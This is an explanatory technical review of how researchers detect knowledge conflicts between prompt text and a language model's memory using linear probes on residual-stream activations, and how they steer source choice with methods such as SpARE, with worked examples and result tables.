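# Detecting and steering knowledge conflicts from residual-stream activations

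## What a knowledge conflict is and how activations are read and edited

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the text in a language model's prompt and what the model stored in its weights during training. Suppose a prompt includes a passage stating "The capital of France is Lyon" and then asks for the capital of France. The model's training text named Paris many times. The answer "Lyon" comes from contextual knowledge, which is whatever the prompt supplies, while "Paris" comes from parametric knowledge, or memory, which is what the model can answer from its weights alone. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and here the first token determines which city it names.

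Neither the model's memory nor the prompt is always reliable. In an example from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), a model trained before the 2026 final has stored Argentina as the men's football world champion, and a prompt reporting Spain's win should override that memory. When an attacker plants a false sentence in the prompt, memory is the better source.

They tested 31 open models on prompts like the Lyon one, with a single false sentence followed by the question, a format that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. Most models also gave it more often when the country was frequently mentioned, though the largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect. Replacing the single sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the contextual answer more probable in every model. In one model, rewording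 the question changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Source choice, meaning whether the answer follows context or memory, therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a result from one template may not hold for another.

### Conflicts between passages and within memory

Fouilhé and colleagues divide conflicts into three kinds, following a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues. In the Lyon prompt, the context conflicts with the model's memory, which is what "knowledge conflict" usually means.

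Two passages in one prompt can also contradict each other, one naming Lyon and the other Paris. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) covers this case with 5,781 samples, including misinformation, facts that changed over time and differences of perspective. The seven models it tested tended to favour evidence that appeared earlier in the prompt. This order bias cannot arise in the Lyon prompt, which contains only one claim.

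A model can also hold contradictory facts in its weights because its training text contained both. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They invented 2,000 people, gave half of them two biographies that differed in one fact (the university or the employer), and continued training four small models on the biographies. A prompt such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" then had two stored completions. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty about the next token fell from layer to layer just as it did in a control model trained without the contradictory biographies. At layer 40 the two models began to differ, and uncertainty rose again in the conflicted one. An experimenter cannot remove this kind of conflict by deleting or rewriting a passage in the prompt, as they can when the context contradicts the model's memory.

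### The residual stream and the final prompt position

All these models are transformers. A transformer assigns each token position a vector of d numbers (4,096 in Llama3-8B), and each layer adds two further vectors to it. One, a, comes from the attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions. The other, m, comes from a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each position separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out the normalisation steps, layer l updates it as follows:

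h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

In the Lyon prompt, attention can carry "Lyon" from the passage to the end of the prompt, while the mention of France in the question can call up "Paris" from the weights. Both contributions end up in one vector at the final prompt position, the last token before the answer. After the last layer, the model multiplies that vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the first answer token. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) therefore read the activation at this position in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. Earlier positions are less useful because each position in these models can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the vector at "Lyon" in the passage contains no information about a question that comes later.

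The method can separate the two answers only if their first tokens differ. "Paris" and "Lyon" meet this condition, but "New York" and "New Orleans" may share the first token "New". Pham and colleagues built their synthetic names so that the first token identified each one.

One can also use the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to a middle layer's vector to see which token already scores highest there. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to track log P(contextual answer) − log P(memorised answer) through the layers, and found that the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Earlier layers may still carry information about the conflict, because the output matrix picks out next-token predictions, and a fact such as "this passage contradicts memory" need not be encoded as one.

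Earlier studies looked for the choice between memorised and contextual answers in attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block. Yu and colleagues (2023) reported heads that promote one answer or the other, and Ortu and colleagues (2024) traced how a fact and a counterfactual compete inside the model. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) placed the conflict in late heads that combine information from memory and context. Li and colleagues (2025) then showed that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, which weakens the case for steering through any single head.

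### Reading an activation with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation vector h and estimates whether some property holds. In its usual form, logistic regression, it learns one weight per dimension:

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The product w·h is a weighted sum of the entries of h, and σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. The labels determine what the probe detects. To detect a conflict, Zhao and colleagues paired each question with a passage that agrees with the model's memory (y = 0) and with one that contradicts it (y = 1). To predict source choice, they kept only the contradicting passages and labelled each prompt by the answer the model then gave. Success at the first task does not imply success at the second.

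Training adjusts w to make the correct labels probable. In the follow-up paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) minimise −log P(y = correct label) + λ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The second term pushes most weights towards zero, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. Zhao and colleagues also keep the training and test questions separate.

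The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two conflict prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two prompts without conflict score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order (0.6 against 0.7 is the exception), so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC needs no cut-off between "conflict" and "no conflict", so a high value does not provide a good cut-off for practical use.

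A probe shows that information is present in h, but not whether the model uses it to pick its answer. Testing that requires editing h.

### Editing an activation

The plainest edit adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. To find the vector, one collects activations from conflict prompts that the model answered from context, collects others from conflict prompts that it answered from memory, and subtracts the averages:

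v = mean(h, answered from context) − mean(h, answered from memory)

h′ = h + αv

This method is called difference-in-means steering, where v is the steering direction and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards "Lyon" and a negative α pushes it towards "Paris". Zhao and colleagues use a version called ActAdd as a baseline for steering. They warn that an edit strong enough to change which source the model relies on can add noise and lower accuracy, so a steering test has to check what happens to answers that needed no change.

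Since w·h′ = w·h + α(w·v), steering shifts the probe's weighted sum by the same amount on every prompt, whether or not the prompt already leaned towards context. The directions w and v can differ. Training the probe finds the direction that best separates two groups, but adding that direction to the activations may have little effect on the answer.

Another kind of edit, an interchange, replaces part of an activation with its value from an unedited run on a different prompt. Pham and colleagues interchanged the outputs of whole attention layers and measured the change in an answer's probability. The replacement is a value the model produces without editing, whereas h + αv with a large α may be far from any activation the model normally produces.

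Both the probe and the mean difference treat h as a single block, although the individual dimensions of h each take part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to untangle them. It is a separate network, trained on a large number of activations from one layer, that rewrites h as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how active each entry is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

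z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and the dictionary vectors f₁ to fₙ are the columns of D. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so no entry can have a negative activation. A dictionary entry together with its value zᵢ is called an SAE feature. The SAEs that Zhao and colleagues used for Llama3-8B have 131,072 features for 4,096 dimensions, or 32 per dimension. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² while holding most zᵢ at zero, either with a penalty or by keeping only the k largest values.

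Adding αfᵢ to h steers with one feature, using the same formula as before, with fᵢ in place of v. This could make edits more precise: if a few features govern source choice, an edit can change those and leave the rest alone. SpARE, the method from the same paper, is based on this hope. However, the rebuilt ĥ only approximates h, so replacing h with ĥ also loses whatever the dictionary failed to capture.

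### Building a conflict and scoring the answer

Researchers mostly build conflict datasets either by swapping names in existing passages or by having a language model write new passages, as *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes. Of the two datasets that appear most often in this field, NQSwap uses the first method and MacNoise uses the second.

NQSwap comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021). They started from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia passages, and used software to find the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. The software then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a different, randomly chosen answer of the same type from the dataset. In one passage on the First World War, for example, the United States declares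 war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They graded a sample by hand and judged 84% of the passages with such swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages.

Swapping names can make a passage inconsistent. In one example from *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023), Patrick Denham has become the founder of Victoria's Secret, but his wife is still Gaye Raymond. The researchers found such mismatches in 27.5% of the swapped documents they checked. For their MacNoise dataset, they instead had GPT-4 rewrite the evaluation passages and GPT-3.5-turbo the training passages. They told the models to keep each passage about the same length and make it support a different answer to the question instead of the original one. They found no such mismatches in the sample they checked by hand. The rewrites also misled models more than the name swaps did. GPT-3.5 answered 50.4% of the development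 questions correctly with intact documents, 22.7% when name swaps had corrupted about 35% of them, and 16.0% when GPT-4 had rewritten the same share.

Hong and colleagues made MacNoise for conflicts among retrieved documents, and later work reuses its passages to contradict a model's memory. They worried that models trained on passages with substituted text would learn to spot the awkward substitutions as a shortcut. A conflict probe runs the same risk because its positive examples are altered passages and its negative examples are intact ones. MacNoise does not remove this risk, since its instructions also called for a completely different style from the original, and a probe could learn the style instead of the conflict.

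A false passage creates a conflict only if the model has the true answer in memory. The standard check is a closed-book test, which asks the question without any passage. Skipping this test can mislead. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models almost never answered from memory when asked for a book's author under conflict, but these models also recalled none of those authors without a conflict, so they had no memorised answer for the prompt to contradict. Longpre and colleagues used a weaker filter and kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage, which it might have done just by reading the passage. In the steering paper by Zhao and colleagues, the example questions placed before each test question had all passed a closed-book test. Their passages agreed with memory, so the examples set the answer format without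 hinting at which source to follow.

Exact match identifies which source an answer came from by comparing the output with both candidates, after minor clean-up of capitals, punctuation and articles. "Paris" counts as parametric, "Lyon" as contextual, and anything else as neither. Longpre and colleagues combine the first two counts into a memorisation ratio, p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute)), which leaves out answers that match neither candidate. A substantial share of answers fell into that group, since their main model, trained on Natural Questions, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time and gave the original at most 20% of the time.

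Some answers fall into the third group only because the matching is strict. Among 40 such answers to same-type swaps, a fifth were one of the two candidates in different words, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", while almost half appeared nowhere in the passage. Fouilhé and colleagues avoid the matching problem with a second measure, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two full answers and picks the more probable answer. This measure counts every prompt as either context or memory, even if the model would have given neither answer when writing freely.

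## A linear probe that detects the conflict before the first answer token

Language models often repeat an error from a document without pointing it out. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five frontier models multiple-choice questions, each with a document that supported a wrong option. They kept only questions that all five models could answer correctly from memory, so every prompt contained a knowledge conflict. Only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning traces, which chat products often hide, than in their answers.

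Written answers are therefore an unreliable way to detect a conflict. Wang and colleagues had proposed an alternative in 2023, in which the model is prompted to write down what it remembers and then compare the passage with it sentence by sentence. This takes several extra runs per question. Zhao and colleagues looked for a signal that needs less computation, using the activations that the model already produces before the first answer token.

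### Two groups of prompts

Each question appears in two prompts, one with a passage that agrees with the model's memory and one with a passage that contradicts it. Zhao and colleagues ran the model on both groups of prompts and recorded three vectors per layer at the final prompt position: the attention output a, the MLP output m and the hidden state h (the residual stream after that layer). They then trained a separate logistic regression on each vector to predict which group a prompt came from. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so this makes 96 probes. They trained each probe 20 times with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

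The training and test sets share no questions, so to score well a probe has to use something that many conflict prompts have in common rather than recognise individual questions.

### Where in the network the signal appears

On NQSwap, the best probes for Llama3-8B classified about 90% of the test prompts correctly. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers, rose from about layer 8 to a peak at about layer 14, then fell slightly towards the last layer.

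Part of this profile may reflect how information moves from the passage to the last token. In the follow-up paper, Zhao and colleagues mention that the last token of their prompts is a colon. If the prompts in both groups end in the same colon, the vector there can differ between groups only after attention has brought in information from the passage. The rise from layer 8 could mark where the model detects a conflict, or just where enough of the passage has reached the colon.

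After layer 14, the probes on a and m did much worse than those on h. Of the three, only h keeps what earlier layers added. Zhao and colleagues conclude that later layers probably add no information about the conflict.

Probes on Llama2-7B showed the same profile on NQSwap, MacNoise and a third dataset, ConflictQA, peaking at layers 13 to 14. In the follow-up paper, probes on Gemma2-9B also scored best in the middle layers. The researchers fitted new probes for each model and dataset, so these results replicate the pattern but don't show whether a probe trained on one model or dataset works on another.

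A transfer test appears in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025). The researchers trained conflict detectors on MQuAKE, a dataset that contains facts before and after an edit, and applied them unchanged to three question-answering datasets. Their detector is a small neural network with several layers, so it can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. It also works on smaller units of text. Another model first splits the passage into single factual statements, and the detector then classifies the activation that each statement produces. Its accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

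| Model | MQuAKE (held-out part) | FaithEval | ConFiQA | SQuAD with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97.3 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 82.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 96.5 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 79.6 |
| Mistral 0.3 | 98.4 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 82.6 |

The detectors lost 10 to 17 percentage points on new datasets but stayed far above chance. The signal therefore does not depend entirely on the wording of one dataset, although a detector's score on its training dataset overstates how well it will do on others.

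Detectors with more layers and more training data also did better. A two-layer detector trained on 200 examples reached only 56.4%, a three-layer one trained on 1,000 examples reached 86.7%, and a five-layer one trained on 5,000 reached 87.4%. Because size and data increased together, this comparison cannot separate their effects. The researchers also used the detector to mark conflicting statements when training a model to follow its context. Marking the conflicts accurately evidently improved the model's answers. Their F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) was 61.7 without a detector, 60.3 with a random one and 74.4 with the three-layer one.

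Researchers have since looked for conflicts in code generation as well, in *That's Deprecated!* (2025).

### Predicting which source the model will follow

Zhao and colleagues trained source-choice probes on the conflict prompts alone to predict which answer the model will give, which detecting a conflict does not reveal. On NQSwap with Llama3-8B, the probes' performance rose gradually from the first layer to layer 16. In the additional runs, with Llama2-7B and on MacNoise, accuracy was highest at around layer 17.

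A probe's raw accuracy can be misleading because models do not choose the two sources equally often. In the follow-up paper, Llama3-8B without steering gave the contextual answer to about 69% of MacNoise questions and the memorised one to about 19%. A probe that always predicted "context" would therefore be right for 79% of the answers that matched either source.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, avoided this problem by balancing the two groups. They also tested whether a source-choice probe works on new kinds of facts. They had a model complete a sentence such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of" and took its answer as the memorised one. From the other answers that fit the same relation, they picked the three to which the model gave the lowest probability, such as "Japan". The test prompt states the false fact and then repeats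 the opening of the sentence, which the model completes with either "Japan" or the memorised country. After balancing, they had about 2,000 prompts per model.

Tighidet and colleagues divided the relations into eight groups, such as geography, religion and employment, then trained a probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. The best result, 87% where chance is 50%, came from the MLP activations at layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, read at the last token of the prompt. Probes on Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B also scored above chance. As a control, they trained probes on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false fact, and these stayed at about 50%.

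Two details make the 87% average less reliable than it looks. It is weighted by group size, and the groups range from six examples for naming to 2,815 for geography and language. The models also rarely answered from memory, so balancing the data meant discarding most of the contextual answers. Scores varied considerably depending on which random subset was kept, with standard deviations of up to 11 percentage points. The researchers report that their conclusions held for every subset they tried.

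### Skewed activations when context wins

Zhao and colleagues also found a difference that needs no trained probe. When Llama3-8B answered from context, a few dimensions of the hidden state held more of its total size than when it answered from memory. They call this skewness, though the word here means concentration and not the lopsidedness that statisticians usually mean by it. They measured it in three ways:

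- Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries after standardising them, so a few extreme entries make it large.
- The Gini index is 0 when all entries have the same size and approaches 1 when one entry holds nearly everything.
- The Hoyer measure is (√d − ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂) / (√d − 1), where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖h‖₂ the ordinary length of the vector.

The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have Euclidean length 2, but the Hoyer measure is 1 for the first, which has a single large entry, and 0 for the second, whose entries are all equal.

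On NQSwap, the gap between contextual and memorised answers was clear from layer 20 to layer 30 in Llama3-8B and from layer 17 onwards in Llama2-7B. The patterns on MacNoise and ConflictQA were similar. The attention and MLP outputs did not show this pattern, and neither ‖h‖₁ nor ‖h‖₂ differed significantly between the two kinds of answer.

The gap appears after the layer where the source-choice probe performs best, so it is of little use as an early warning. It may result from the model's choice rather than contribute to it. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

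### Does detection come before the decision?

The conflict probe peaks at layer 14 and the source-choice probe at layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer from this that the model decides which source to use after it has detected the conflict. The order is the same in Llama2-7B, so it is probably not specific to one model.

However, a peak marks the layer where a linear probe reads a property best, and the model may compute that property earlier. The source-choice probe improves steadily from the first layer, which suggests that some information about the outcome is available well before layer 14. The two probes are also trained on different data, since the source-choice probe uses only conflict prompts where the answer matched one of the two sources. The two-layer gap between their peaks is therefore weak evidence for two stages of processing.

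Tighidet and colleagues could predict above chance which source the model would use at the word "Japan" in the false statement, before the model had processed the sentence it was to complete. This is possible because the false statement in their prompts already names both Elvis Presley and the relation, so a clash with memory can arise there. If the outcome is partly predictable at that point, the choice cannot depend only on what happens between layers 14 and 16 at the final position.

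Tighidet and colleagues counted how often each subject appears in The Pile, a large collection of training text, and found that subjects were more frequent when the model answered from memory than when it followed the prompt. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting how familiar the model is with a subject such as Elvis Presley, without detecting the choice between memory and prompt. That familiarity exists before any conflict and makes an answer from memory more likely, but doesn't determine it.

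Testing the inference requires an intervention, such as removing only the conflict probe's direction from the activations at layer 14 and seeing whether the model's answers shift between context and memory. Removing a random direction of the same size would show how much any edit disturbs the answers. If the answers changed only when the probe's direction was removed, the model would be using the detected conflict in its choice. Zhao and colleagues ran the reverse test, steering the choice and then applying the conflict probe again. Experiments on source authority test more directly whether a model uses what a probe can read. For now, the layer profile shows only the order in which two properties become easiest to read, not whether one causes the other.

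### A conflict with memory or an altered passage?

A more serious doubt is that the conflict probe may not detect conflict at all. Only the conflict prompts contain altered passages, so a probe that detected alterations, regardless of the model's memory, could get the same 90%.

At least two kinds of clue can reveal that a passage was altered, and neither requires the model to have the correct answer in memory. The passage may contradict itself, as the swapped passage about the founder of Victoria's Secret did. It may also be implausible in general. For example, a reader who knows roughly when the First World War took place will find a declaration of war on Taiwan odd, even without remembering which country the original passage named.

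Using different questions for training and testing does not remove this problem, because the signs of alteration appear in both sets. The source-choice probe is safer because all of its prompts contain a false statement, but it could still be detecting how implausible each statement is.

Other work shows that a conflict probe could plausibly succeed by detecting which evidence the prompt contains, rather than a conflict. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) kept the question fixed, varied the evidence before it, and trained linear classifiers on the question's tokens to recover which version the prompt contained. This is close to what the conflict probe does, but the paper interprets success as a sign that the layer encodes the context, without reference to a conflict. It also warns that probe accuracy depends partly on how well the classifier can fit data, and uses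 a measure of usable information instead.

Probes can also detect contradictions within the prompt. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* trained a logistic-regression probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to separate prompts with contradictory evidence from consistent versions. Most of the six kinds of conflict reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle or late layers. Conflicts over time and over people or things with the same name became detectable first, and those involving misinformation or faulty reasoning became detectable in later layers. The order was the same in GPT-OSS-20B. These probes detect conflict between pieces of evidence, so they can score well even if the model doesn't remember the right answer. A swapped passage that contradicts itself could produce a similar signal.

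The detector from *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* partly answers the objection. It reads one statement at a time, so the statement has no neighbouring sentence to contradict, and the detector still reached 97 to 98% on MQuAKE for two of the three models. But the conflicting statements in MQuAKE are edited facts, and a model may represent an edited fact as implausible even if it has not learned the original.

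A proper control would use altered passages about facts the model does not know. Four kinds of prompt are then available:

| | The model knows the original answer | The model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Intact passage | No conflict | No conflict |
| Altered passage | Conflict | Altered, with no memory to contradict |

One would train the probe on facts the model knows, as before, and then measure how well it separates intact from altered passages about facts the model doesn't know. If the probe detects a clash with memory, its AUROC on unknown facts should fall to about 0.5. If it detects alterations, its AUROC should stay about as high as on known facts. A value in between would mean it uses both signals.

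Most of the material for this control already exists, since every closed-book test produces questions that the model fails. It is harder to make sure that the model does not know the answers. *Task Matters* (2025) counts a fact as known only if the model gives the same answer to every rewording of a question and rejects the alternative, and describes the result as a conservative lower bound on what the model believes. This test works well for selecting known facts, but a fact that fails it may still be partly known. Safer choices for the control would be questions that the model gets wrong under every wording, with a different guess each time, or questions about invented people like those that Pham and colleagues used.

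Some labels in the literature are unsuitable for training a conflict probe. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) counts a question as conflicting whenever the model cannot answer it correctly without the passage. This groups questions for which the model has stored a wrong answer with questions for which it has stored none. A probe trained on these labels might learn to detect missing knowledge instead of conflict.

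A useful companion test would use the opposite case, an unaltered passage that conflicts with what the model has stored. For example, a model that has stored Argentina as the football world champion could be given a genuine report of Spain's win. Only a probe that detects conflicts, rather than alterations, should flag this passage.

It seems that nobody has published the control with unknown facts. Zhao and colleagues do not report one in either paper. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that their prompts never include passages that agree with memory or are unrelated to it. Until someone runs the control, the 90% is best understood as a probe's accuracy at separating altered from intact passages when the model knows the original answer. Memory may well contribute to that figure, but the published experiments don't show how much.

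### How many alarms would be right

Even a probe that detects genuine conflicts could raise mostly false alarms in practice if conflicts are rare. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues use one conflicting and one supporting passage for each question, so about half of the prompts contain a conflict. The share could be much lower in a system that retrieves documents from a reasonably reliable collection.

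Suppose that 5% of prompts contain a conflict, and that the probe has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the conflicts) and a specificity of 90% (it stays silent on 90% of the other prompts). Out of 1,000 prompts, 50 contain a conflict and the probe flags 45 of them. It also flags 10% of the remaining 950, which is 95 prompts. The share of alarms that are right, known as the precision, is therefore

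45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

The general formula, with sensitivity s, specificity t and a share π of prompts in conflict, is

precision = sπ / (sπ + (1 − t)(1 − π))

The same probe has a precision of 90% when half the prompts contain a conflict, but only 8% when one in a hundred does. If 50 of 1,000 prompts contain a conflict, nine out of ten alarms will be right only if the probe raises no more than 5 false alarms on the other 950, a specificity of about 99.5%. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but also makes the probe miss more conflicts, and the size of this trade-off cannot be determined from a reported accuracy of 90%.

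AUROC does not depend on the share of prompts that contain a conflict, so it does not reveal this problem. Zhao and colleagues also report the AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity as the cut-off changes. It does depend on this share. A random ranking gets an AUPRC of about 0.5 when half the prompts contain a conflict and about 0.05 when 5% do, so an AUPRC from a balanced test set does not apply to everyday use.

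Conflicts make up an even smaller share of cases when a probe checks every token of a long answer instead of only the end of the prompt. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) builds such a probe for models that reason over images and text, and describes tokens with a conflict as "extremely sparse". It gives these tokens more weight in training, because otherwise the probe could do well by never reporting a conflict. The extra weight does not make conflicts more common in use, and it tends to push the predicted probabilities too high. They would need to be recalibrated before a score of 0.9 could be treated as a 90% chance of conflict.

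Whether a precision of 32% is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. If it triggers a slower check, such as the sentence-by-sentence comparison that Wang and colleagues proposed, the system runs that check on 140 prompts instead of 1,000 and still covers 45 of the 50 conflicts. If it warns the user, about two in three warnings would be wrong, and people might soon ignore them. If it triggers steering, the system edits the activations of 95 prompts where context and memory agreed, and any noise from the edit can only make those answers worse.

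## SpARE: choosing between context and memory with sparse-autoencoder features

Once a probe has flagged a conflict, a system still needs a way to make the model answer from the better source. Zhao and colleagues propose SpARE (Sparse Auto-Encoder-based Representation Engineering), which uses a small set of SAE features to edit the activation at the final prompt position and can steer the answer toward either the context or the model's memory. In one example, a passage describes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as the singer who wrote "Shake It Off", and the prompt asks who wrote the song. Llama2-7B answers "Geoffrey Hinton" when steered toward the context and "Taylor Swift" when steered toward memory. A person or another program has to choose the direction, because SpARE cannot judge which source is right.

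### Finding the features

Zhao and colleagues ran the model on conflict prompts only and grouped the prompts by whether the model gave the contextual or the memorised answer. They passed each prompt's final-position activation through the SAE encoder, which produces a list z of 131,072 feature values, and averaged these lists within each group.

SpARE weights the averages by the model's confidence in its answer, which helped slightly. For a contextual answer C with a memorised alternative M, the printed weight is log P(C) / (log P(C) + log P(M)). Taken literally, this formula gives more weight to answers the model is less sure of, because the logarithm of a probability is negative and approaches zero as the probability rises. An answer with P(C) = 0.9 and P(M) = 0.05 gets a weight of about 0.03, while one with 0.5 and 0.4 gets about 0.43. The code may differ from the printed formula, but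 this matters little given the slight gain.

Most of the 131,072 features have nothing to do with source choice. To find those that do, Zhao and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each feature's value Zᵢ and the source Y of the answer:

I(Zᵢ; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z) P(y))]

The sum runs over the feature's values z and the two sources y. It measures how much the feature's value reveals about the source. Suppose the model answered 100 prompts from context and 100 from memory, and a feature was active on 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. With logarithms to base 2, its mutual information is

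2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.28 bits

A feature active equally often in both groups would score 0, and one active on every contextual answer and no memorised answer would score 1 bit. Real feature values are continuous, so Zhao and colleagues used a standard software estimator instead of counting.

SpARE then ranks each layer's features by mutual information and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share, K, of the layer's total mutual information. K was 7% for Llama3-8B, 6% for Llama2-7B and 1% for Gemma2-9B, whose SAEs have a different design and much sparser activations. For Gemma2-9B, this left about 400 features across six layers, roughly 0.05% of the features in those layers.

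Mutual information shows that a feature is linked to source choice, but not in which direction. A selected feature is therefore classed as a context feature if its average value is higher on contextual answers, and as a memory feature otherwise. For Gemma2-9B, about 240 of the selected features were context features and about 160 were memory features. The target list z_C contains the context features' average values on contextual answers, and the target list z_M contains the memory features' average values on memorised answers. All other entries in both lists are zero.

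The ranking is correlational, so a feature may score well because it is active on a type of question for which the model usually follows the passage, even if it does not influence the choice. The method also scores each feature separately. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, reran SpARE as a baseline and criticised this kind of ranking for including many redundant features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) instead criticises rank cut-offs for excluding lower-ranked features that closely resemble the selected ones.

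SpARE needs few examples compared with training a model. Steering improved as Zhao and colleagues went from using 8 activations to 128 to estimate mutual information, and changed little beyond that. They recommend using at least 128.

### One edit in small numbers

To steer towards memory, SpARE removes context features and adds memory features. It compares the target lists with the current prompt's own feature values z and sets two limits:

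z⁻ᵢ = min{zᵢ, z_Cᵢ}

z⁺ᵢ = max{z_Mᵢ − zᵢ, 0}

The first limit means that SpARE never removes more of a feature than the prompt contains. The second means that it only tops a feature up to its usual level on memorised answers, and adds nothing if the feature is already there. The decoder matrix D turns both lists back into residual-stream vectors, and the edit adds their difference to the activation:

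h′ = h + α(−Dz⁻ + Dz⁺)

The decoder's constant vector b appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels out.

Take an SAE with only three features and a prompt on which their values are 5, 1 and 4:

| | Context feature f₁ | Memory feature f₂ | Unrelated feature f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on this prompt, z | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Context target, z_C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory target, z_M | 0 | 4 | 0 |
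| Amount to remove, z⁻ | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount to add, z⁺ | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose that the residual stream has two dimensions, with h = (8, 3), f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The change before scaling is −3f₁ + 3f₂ = (−1.2, 2.4). With α = 2, the edited activation is

h′ = (8, 3) + 2 × (−1.2, 2.4) = (5.6, 7.8)

On another prompt, f₁ might be 0 and f₂ might be 5. The edit is then zero, because there is no context feature to remove and the memory feature is already above its target. Difference-in-means steering would have added the same vector on both prompts. Steering towards context instead uses the same two formulas with z_C and z_M swapped.

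The limits hold strictly only when α is 1. In the example, setting α to 2 subtracts 6 from a feature whose value was 5. Zhao and colleagues used α = 2 for Llama3-8B and 2.2 for Llama2-7B. For Gemma2-9B, they used 3 when steering towards context and 1.8 when steering towards memory. All their main results therefore come from edits that can overshoot the limits.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of changing the feature values and replacing h with the decoded result. Accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they attribute to information lost in the SAE's reconstruction. If ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h, decoding the changed features gives ĥ − Dz⁻ + Dz⁺. SpARE with α = 1 gives the same vector plus h − ĥ, the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the SAE reconstructed (8, 3) as (7.5, 3.4), replacement would shift the activation by (−0.5, 0.4) even when no feature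 needed changing. Replacement would also rule out values of α above 1 in cases like the one above, since an SAE feature cannot have a negative value.

### Results on NQSwap and MacNoise

Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE on prompts with three example questions followed by a test question and its altered passage. They edited only the final prompt position and scored the answers by exact match. On NQSwap, steering Llama3-8B towards memory raised the share of memorised answers from 26.6% to 47.5%, and steering it towards context raised the share of contextual answers from 42.7% to 77.7%. The table gives their percentages for Llama3-8B, with each method set to produce the answer named in the column.

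| Method | NQSwap, memory | NQSwap, context | MacNoise, memory | MacNoise, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6 | 42.7 | 19.0 | 69.4 |
| TaskVec | 24.2 | 41.9 | 21.2 | 88.5 |
| ActAdd | 37.9 | 51.9 | 26.2 | 73.0 |
| SEA (non-linear) | 13.6 | 57.1 | 14.2 | 72.0 |
| DoLa | 25.5 | 44.3 | 16.5 | 68.5 |
| CAD | 33.7 | 65.7 | 28.6 | 78.7 |
| In-context examples | 43.7 | 73.4 | 29.5 | 51.8 |
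| SpARE | 47.5 | 77.7 | 30.7 | 92.2 |

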